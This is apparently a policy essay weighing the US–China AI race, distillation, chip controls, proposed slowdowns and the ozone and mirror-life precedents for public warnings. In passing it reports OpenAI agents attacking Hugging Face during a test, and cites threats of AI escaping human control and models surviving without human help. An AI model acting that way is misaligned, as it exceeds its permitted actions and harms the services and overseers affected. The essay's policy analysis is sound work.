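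Epoch AI agrees that a laboratory still has to do much of this trial-and-error training itself, but a good start may make it much cheaper. ChinaTalk adds that code is a special case, because a Chinese laboratory can copy the code an American model writes, test whether it works and continue training from there. Programming is also where China appears to have copied the most and to be closest to the United States.

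Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic first exposed "very mixed". It notes that most distillation just uses a model to clean up existing data, which many models can do. Interconnected, another blog, argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, and that the country's technology giants have much less need to. It pointed out that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The accusation weakens that argument, but it doesn't show that Alibaba needed those messages.

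Chinese companies have also made discoveries. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in efficiency research, including a DeepSeek method that reduces the memory a model needs. But it argues that most of these innovations go into products that imitate American ones. A source told its writer that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it did not close the gap between imitation and originality.

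The clearest evidence comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to train on other companies' models. A Chinese technology blog reported him as saying that distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake the Americans. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This supports the view that distillation is valuable, since a rich company with many good researchers lost ground by giving it up. But it also shows a large Chinese company choosing independence and accepting the short-term cost. (The Information gave a different reason for the ban, which was that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.)

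Epoch AI notes that American companies can also learn from Chinese ones, particularly from open-weight models. If an American slowdown let a Chinese laboratory get ahead, American companies could study its model and catch up faster than they could have advanced alone. The lost lead would then be less permanent, provided Chinese laboratories still published their best models.

### Closing off chips and models

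One response to China's gains from American technology is to cut off its access and use the longer lead for caution, as Amodei proposes. The United States has begun to do something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users who seem to be distilling them, which means collecting their answers to train other models. OpenAI says its testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data.

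Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic has said it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign middlemen, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A company that sells an AI programmer also cannot hide the code the AI writes. Hindustan Times reports that the defences may also cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

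Washington has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. Rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the doubling rule, losing the rented chips would set China back a little over a month, and losing both would set it back nearly three months. Losing both would widen the American lead by almost as much as giving up half of American computing power would narrow it.

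Some effects of the controls are already visible. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the company's training would slow and its updates would be late. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases. The largest companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but small laboratories need to release new models regularly to raise money. Chinese companies might still get around the controls, since middlemen could rent chips in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

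A slowdown in the United States also slows China only as long as China depends on American models. Cutting off access lengthens the American lead, but it also pushes Chinese companies towards ByteDance's choice. If China learned to do without American models and chips, it would keep going at its own pace however long the Americans waited. Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret shutting their rivals out. That seems a real danger if the slowdown comes later, but less of one if it comes soon, because China cannot build its own advanced chip industry in a year or two.

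### Why no lead feels large enough

Even a long lead may not make Washington willing to slow down. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI policy, recently asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could regulate comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies they supported that they always wanted a larger lead.

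Sacks is a good example, though not one she gives. His estimate of the lead grew by about three months between 2025 and 2026, but he put the word "only" before both estimates.

Qian thinks people keep worrying because they confuse the gap between the best models with China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a lack of advanced chips and memory, not electricity, holds its laboratories back. China also trains many excellent AI researchers, yet of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Its huge population does not give it an advantage in data either, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and Chinese companies rarely share their data.

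She goes too far in treating the fear as mainly psychological. An official who knows that estimates of the lead range from three months to nine has good reason to want a margin for error. If AI soon speeds up its own development, even a short lead could become a large one, and nobody knows how much of a lead would then be enough. But these are reasons to be cautious in deciding how much lead to require before slowing down. If a safety measure takes six months and officials think they may have overestimated the lead by three, they need an estimated lead of nine months. Someone who won't name any required lead is in effect against slowing down, whatever the evidence.

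In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, makes a related complaint about how politicians and companies talk of a race. He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now, hoping to gain a lead that will let it write the rules later. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow companies down considerably, and winning the race without them makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

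His point about lasting leads partly weakens his own case. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little from racing, but it also has little time for caution. He is more convincing about the effect of rules, because many proposals that critics reject for fear of helping China would hardly slow anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical ones. Large companies would publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if they can. A company could do all of this while training its next model.

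Abiri's evidence that talk of a race weakens regulation consists of speeches, company submissions and government documents. These show that powerful people use the argument, but not that it changes voters' minds. The argument does not always persuade legislators either. In 2025 Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

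In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China and use it to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. They want the government to decide in advance how much automated research is too dangerous. Past that point, it would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing research this way outweigh the harm, partly because governments may do it badly.

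### How China has responded

The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times saw little difference between Amodei and the politicians who rejected his proposal. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American officials wanted to preserve their country's dominance and American companies wanted to stop China from catching up. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose vast investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. China Daily, another state newspaper, called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit".

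These critics have a point. Amodei asked American companies to slow down, but he also asked the government to make it harder for China to obtain chips and learn from American models. To China, that looks like a request to slow down more than the United States. Ma also predicted that none of the American companies would actually slow down, but ten weeks later Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its competitors.

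Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, argues that Beijing takes AI risks seriously despite its dismissive response. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says Beijing plans a good deal of regulation but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Beijing also describes a ban on distillation as an unfair trade practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise presents distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have started to call theft.

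Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned about AI in public. In 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and his colleagues Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The article warned that advanced AI could lead to an irreversible loss of human control and called on governments to prepare. Their participation shows that the concern is not only Western, but it is not evidence that any Chinese laboratory has held back as a result.

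China has slowed its own companies before, mostly out of concern about political content. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls in *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 companies held up new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and processed the first approvals. The delay came just after ChatGPT appeared, when American companies were releasing products as fast as they could, yet by January 2025 DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI. A delay of a few months at an important moment did not stop China from competing, which is some evidence that a similar delay would not stop the United States. But China was following then, and a follower can make up lost time by copying.

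Sheehan thinks this system has left China well prepared to control models that can carry out cyberattacks, if its leaders come to fear them as much as they fear political dissent. The companies already have to test each model and submit the results. Beijing could add a test for hacking without creating a new agency, and might do so to protect its own banks and power stations even without an agreement with Washington.

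### The dialogue agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue, Reuters reported. The talks were due to begin in November.

If China also agreed to slow down, the length of the American lead would matter much less. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could regulate without such an agreement, at least for a while, so it could also enter talks without needing a quick result. Its negotiators would still have to offer something China wants, most obviously chips or access to American models. Giving China either would shorten the lead that is supposed to give the United States room to be cautious.

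The incident channel may be easier to agree on than any limit on development, because neither country wants to mistake an accident for an attack. The channel works only if both governments admit to their accidents. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that might make Beijing reconsider letting companies publish their most powerful models. But she expects Beijing would close access to the models without telling other countries what had happened, based on its behaviour over COVID-19.

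## Whether policy can be built in time without public warnings

If the American and Chinese governments ever agree to limit AI, they will first have to settle what to limit, how to check it and what to do about cheating. Defenders of public warnings say this work takes years and cannot start while the danger is a secret. Their argument has four parts:

1. Laws and treaties on a new technology take years to make.
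2. They need support from the public at home and from other governments.
3. People will not give that support unless they can discuss the danger openly.
4. So if the people who understand a technology keep quiet, joint restraint will not be available when it is needed.

If nobody prepares for joint restraint, a government that later becomes alarmed can only race or hold back alone. Holding back alone is the unilateral restraint that critics blame on public warnings.

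The first two premises are usually true. One exception is President Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, which took three weeks to prepare and needed no public campaign. But Bush already commanded those weapons, and no president has that kind of authority over AI companies. The European Union's AI Act is more typical. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

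Companies also need public policy before they can agree to slow down together, because such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

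A public warning is meant to address the first half of the dilemma by predicting the harm, but an early prediction may be right about the danger and still too vague to base rules on. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not press for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it could not say exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping that legislators could use the information later. This reasoning is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company that would have had to obey the stricter laws.

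Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. Applying that advice to AI depends on which decisions will stay reversible.

### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) imagines that the major governments decide advanced AI is too dangerous. In this scenario, they ban training runs above a certain size, keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and inspect one another. The plan focuses on training because it is hard to hide, since a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

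The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. These are continued improvement in training methods, a new and far more efficient kind of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of a model that can survive without human help.

Better training methods could defeat the plan quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years. At the faster rate, that drop would take little more than a year. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

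Only four of the 15 are rated as reversible, and three of those are political: lobbying by AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and a lack of credible penalties. A government can therefore change its mind late, but by then the technology may have made its new policy unworkable. This is a good reason to start early, particularly if public opinion takes years to shift.

Barnett's argument is weaker support for public warnings. Barnett concedes that nobody can say where the point of no return is, and advises acting before there are clearer signs. That advice would have been just as valid in 2016, so a government cannot use it to decide how early to act. Some of the proposed first steps, such as tracking chips and stopping smugglers, also appeal to officials who only want to stay ahead of China. But it would be much harder to get a legislature to approve compulsory reports from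 AI companies and mutual inspection with a rival without explaining what they were for.

### The ban on spray cans

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the best historical case for speaking out early. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. They also held a press conference, warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFC sprays.

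Shoppers and companies reacted before the government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, stood to lose as much as 25 per cent of its CFC business and asked officials to wait two or three years for better science.

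The National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976. Two years later the United States banned nonessential CFC sprays, cutting CFC use in aerosols by more than 90 per cent, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark adopted similar bans.

The European Community, the largest producer, did not. In 1980 it agreed to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent from the 1976 level and to cap production capacity, but its factories were running well below the cap. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that the Community's position rested largely on the claims of a few companies, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem. He recalled finding an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick had been the chief American negotiator and was describing his opponents, but a detail as specific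 as the letterhead is hard to dismiss.

### What the European producers gained

For the American ban, the answer to the first three of the four questions is clearly yes. A warning changed a decision, the decision was restraint, and the main rival did much less. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban, while ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays. This is one of the clearest cases of the pattern that critics of warnings describe.

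The rivals' gain may still be smaller than it looks. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so most factories supplied customers nearby. When Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, American factories lost sales that European factories did not necessarily win. Suppose American factories make 45 of every 100 tons sold worldwide and then lose 20 tons of sales at home. Their share falls from 45 to 31 per cent, even if no foreign factory sells an extra ton. The Europeans benefited more clearly from keeping their own aerosol business and putting off the cost of replacing it.

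### Why DuPont changed sides

For several years the American example seemed to have failed. Public interest faded once the sprays were gone. Reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, much lower than earlier estimates, and DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes. World CFC production rose again as more people bought refrigerators and air-conditioned cars.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. The next year American environmental officials called for an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production. DuPont's own scientists calculated that continued growth would seriously damage the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits.

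DuPont also had a commercial motive. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs and to face less competition. Customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal, but a worldwide limit would create the market. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, though they later saw that they too could profit from substitutes.

The 1978 ban probably helped persuade DuPont to support an international limit. It had left American factories with too much capacity and kept inflation-adjusted prices flat for more than a decade, so the company had less to protect. The ban also made further American rules a credible threat. An environmental manager at DuPont and the head of the industry's lobbying group both thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An international limit would at least apply to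 the Europeans as well.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning and nine years after the American ban. It required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century, and they later tightened it into a complete phase-out. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, production fell from 1.1 million tons in 1986 to 43,000 tons in 2005 and 63 tons in 2010.

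Unilateral restraint therefore helped to cause the treaty, but it was not enough. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, treats the national spray-can bans as inadequate and places the agreement after the discovery of the Antarctic hole. The 1974 warning still mattered after that discovery. Most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the negotiations, and proof that CFCs were responsible came only after the signing. Without the warning, governments would have had an alarming measurement but no suspected cause.

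Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* questions the usual account, in which the science became certain, the public demanded action and politicians then forced industry to invent substitutes. The dates support his doubts. The science was still unproven when governments signed, and DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, although all were too toxic or expensive to compete.

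### How far ozone resembles AI

Companies that gave up CFCs could eventually sell another chemical that did the same job, but an AI company that gives up a more powerful model has no safer one of equal power to offer. CFCs were also a poor business by 1986, and armed forces didn't expect them to decide a war. Each ton of CFCs adds a little damage, so a country that keeps producing them undoes only part of the benefit of everyone else's restraint, whereas one careless AI developer might undo all of it.

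A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made a treaty easier to negotiate and enforce. AI may be easier still in this respect. In an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, three Berkeley professors point out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. They propose stopping production of chips that can train frontier models while allowing chips that can only run approved ones, so people would keep the benefits of existing AI. They think such a pause could last ten years or more.

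They concede that countries would need a thorough count of the training chips already in use, and that today's leading developers might become monopolists. Their proposal also lacks a company with influence comparable to DuPont's that clearly stands to earn more under a pause than by continuing to build.

### Mirror life

Scientists issued an even earlier warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse these. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade much of the immune system, which recognises ordinary germs partly by their molecular shape. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it spread, it could cause fatal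 infections in people, animals and plants.

The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They asked scientists not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the paper, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as long-lasting drugs.

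Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what limits to set on the research, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but neither step is binding. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China is among the most advanced in the field. In 2022 it reported making the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome, the structure a cell uses to build proteins. Zhu responded to the warning in *Nature*, arguing that people should not confuse useful research on mirror molecules with the creation of a mirror organism, which remained far beyond current science.

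The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to, but they disagree about intermediate steps, especially a complete mirror ribosome, which would make a mirror cell much easier to build. It is unclear which of these steps the Chinese government would allow.

So far, nobody is known to have taken advantage of the scientists who stopped. But stopping was easy, since there was no product to withdraw and no industry to defend, and a state that released a mirror bacterium could not protect its own people from it. The case shows that an early warning can work well when hardly anyone has anything to lose. By 2023, when the best-known AI warnings were published, AI companies already had millions of customers.

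### AI laws that followed warnings

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, at a British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, though it imposed no limits. There had been no AI disaster to prompt the declaration, so the warnings were probably a major cause.

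Warnings also shaped state law. The advocacy arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement backed a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three.

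The EU's AI Act is a mixed case. The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, mostly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing. Legislators added the rules for the most capable general-purpose models during negotiations in 2023, when both ChatGPT and the warnings were in the news. The Commission can now demand information about a model, order a company to withdraw it and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. No American regulator has powers this strong over frontier models.

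### AI laws that followed incidents

Since spring 2026, particular models and accidents have had more influence on how quickly Washington acts. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

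OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing.

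The White House accord of September came after the summer's incidents and Amodei's first essay. It provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary. The Associated Press reports that it leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

| Measure | Main prompt | Binding? | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Warnings | No | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Older concerns, then ChatGPT and warnings | Yes | Little, unless the Commission withdraws a model |
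| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025–26 | Warnings | Yes | Hardly; they mainly require disclosure |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Probably Mythos | No | It may delay a release by weeks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Warnings and incidents | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident | Not yet law | Only in an emergency |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Warnings | Not yet law | Yes, permanently at the top end |

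The laws that public warnings helped produce mostly require paperwork, which counts against the critics' claim that warnings lead to restraint. But the United States still has no binding federal law on frontier models more than three years after the extinction statement, and this weakens the defenders' claim that warnings allow governments to act in time.

Warnings and incidents are also less separate than the table suggests. A shutdown law takes more than two days to devise, and the idea had already appeared in SB 1047, along with outside audits, which Congress is now considering too. The attack on Hugging Face made legislation urgent, but much of the content of the proposals came from people who had been worried for years. If they had kept quiet, legislators would have had to start from nothing after the attack.

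Public opinion may also reflect both warnings and incidents. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The exit poll is poor evidence that voters feared catastrophe, because many were angry about data centres near their homes, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them.

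### Amodei's five principles

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay of 30 November, the requests are more specific than in the first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises what he wants the law to require:

1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
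3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The first three would take little from a company's lead if the company could do the work alongside its research. The last two are restraint. A federal law would impose a 90-day wait on every American company but on no Chinese one, and the wait would recur with each new generation of models. Each wait would set a company back less than 90 days, since other research could continue, but the loss would grow as AI took over more of that research.

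Amodei also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He has critics on both sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that his proposals have been coolly received outside Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think he asks for too little, and want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Sanders argued in the Senate that many of the most knowledgeable people say the technology cannot be controlled, so public warnings influenced his bill more than any other bill now before Congress.

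None of these bills can bind China. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked for an international effort. The critics' complaint about unilateral restraint does not apply to this request, because the restraint would be joint. Researchers in Beijing can also read an open letter, which they could not do with a memo to an employer or a president.

### Whether alarm produces bad rules

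Legislators in a hurry can write a bill that doesn't cover the problem that alarmed them. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors can amend the bill, but if it had passed in the first week of alarm, Congress might have thought the matter settled.

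Rules written calmly can fail too. The blogger thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that the first two would have much force, because a company could satisfy them without taking them seriously. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make government review compulsory but would let a company deploy its model if officials missed the deadline.

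Alarm could even leave the country with weaker rules than it has now. If Congress feels it must pass something, companies may accept a mild federal law in return for getting rid of stricter state ones. Amodei opposes this trade and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about advanced AI. Lori Trahan, who helped write it, has since proposed keeping the more protective state laws.

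### Whether it helps the companies that raise the alarm

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants rules that depend on institutions tied to Anthropic through money, friendship and marriage. This concern is worth taking seriously because an auditor who owes a career to one company may judge its rivals more harshly. The law could require auditors to disclose such ties, or it could assign the work to government testers.

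The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would cover Anthropic but exempt start-ups, which weakens the usual argument that regulation drives out small competitors.

Self-interested support also does not make a rule bad. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and think governments should look for more of them. But the protocol's effect was easier to check, because anyone with the right instruments could measure the ozone layer. The public has no comparable way to tell whether Anthropic's preferred rules have made AI safer.

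### Whether people stop listening

People can lose interest after repeated warnings, especially if the disaster does not happen when predicted. The ozone case suggests that partial success can have the same effect. Americans lost interest after CFC spray cans disappeared, even though most other uses of CFCs continued. A voluntary accord or a weak AI law might similarly persuade people that somebody had dealt with the problem.

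The polls of 2026 show little sign that people have stopped listening to warnings. But those polls followed months of real incidents, so they don't show how long people would keep listening to predictions alone. That uncertainty is a reason for scientists to be exact about what they expect and when. Molina and Rowland named a chemical, a mechanism and a product to ban, and their warning survived ten years of changing estimates.

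### Whether a private warning would do as well

A scientist could instead warn the government in secret. This avoids panic and reveals less to rivals, and it works best when one person can make the decision. Velikhov advised Gorbachev largely in private, and Soviet nuclear tests stopped for nearly 19 months. But secret advice failed to stop the American hydrogen bomb, and an official who rejects a private warning doesn't have to explain why.

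Private warnings are least effective when many people have to act. In 1975 companies abandoned CFC sprays because their customers had heard about the danger, which a confidential report could not have achieved. A secret memo about mirror life might have reached one government's funding agency, but not laboratories in a dozen countries. Private warnings are also a weak basis for a treaty, since a government cannot agree with a rival to limit a danger while hiding it from that rival.

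People who see a risk can also warn the public in general terms and give the technical details only to officials. That would not satisfy critics who fear that any alarm will slow their own side.
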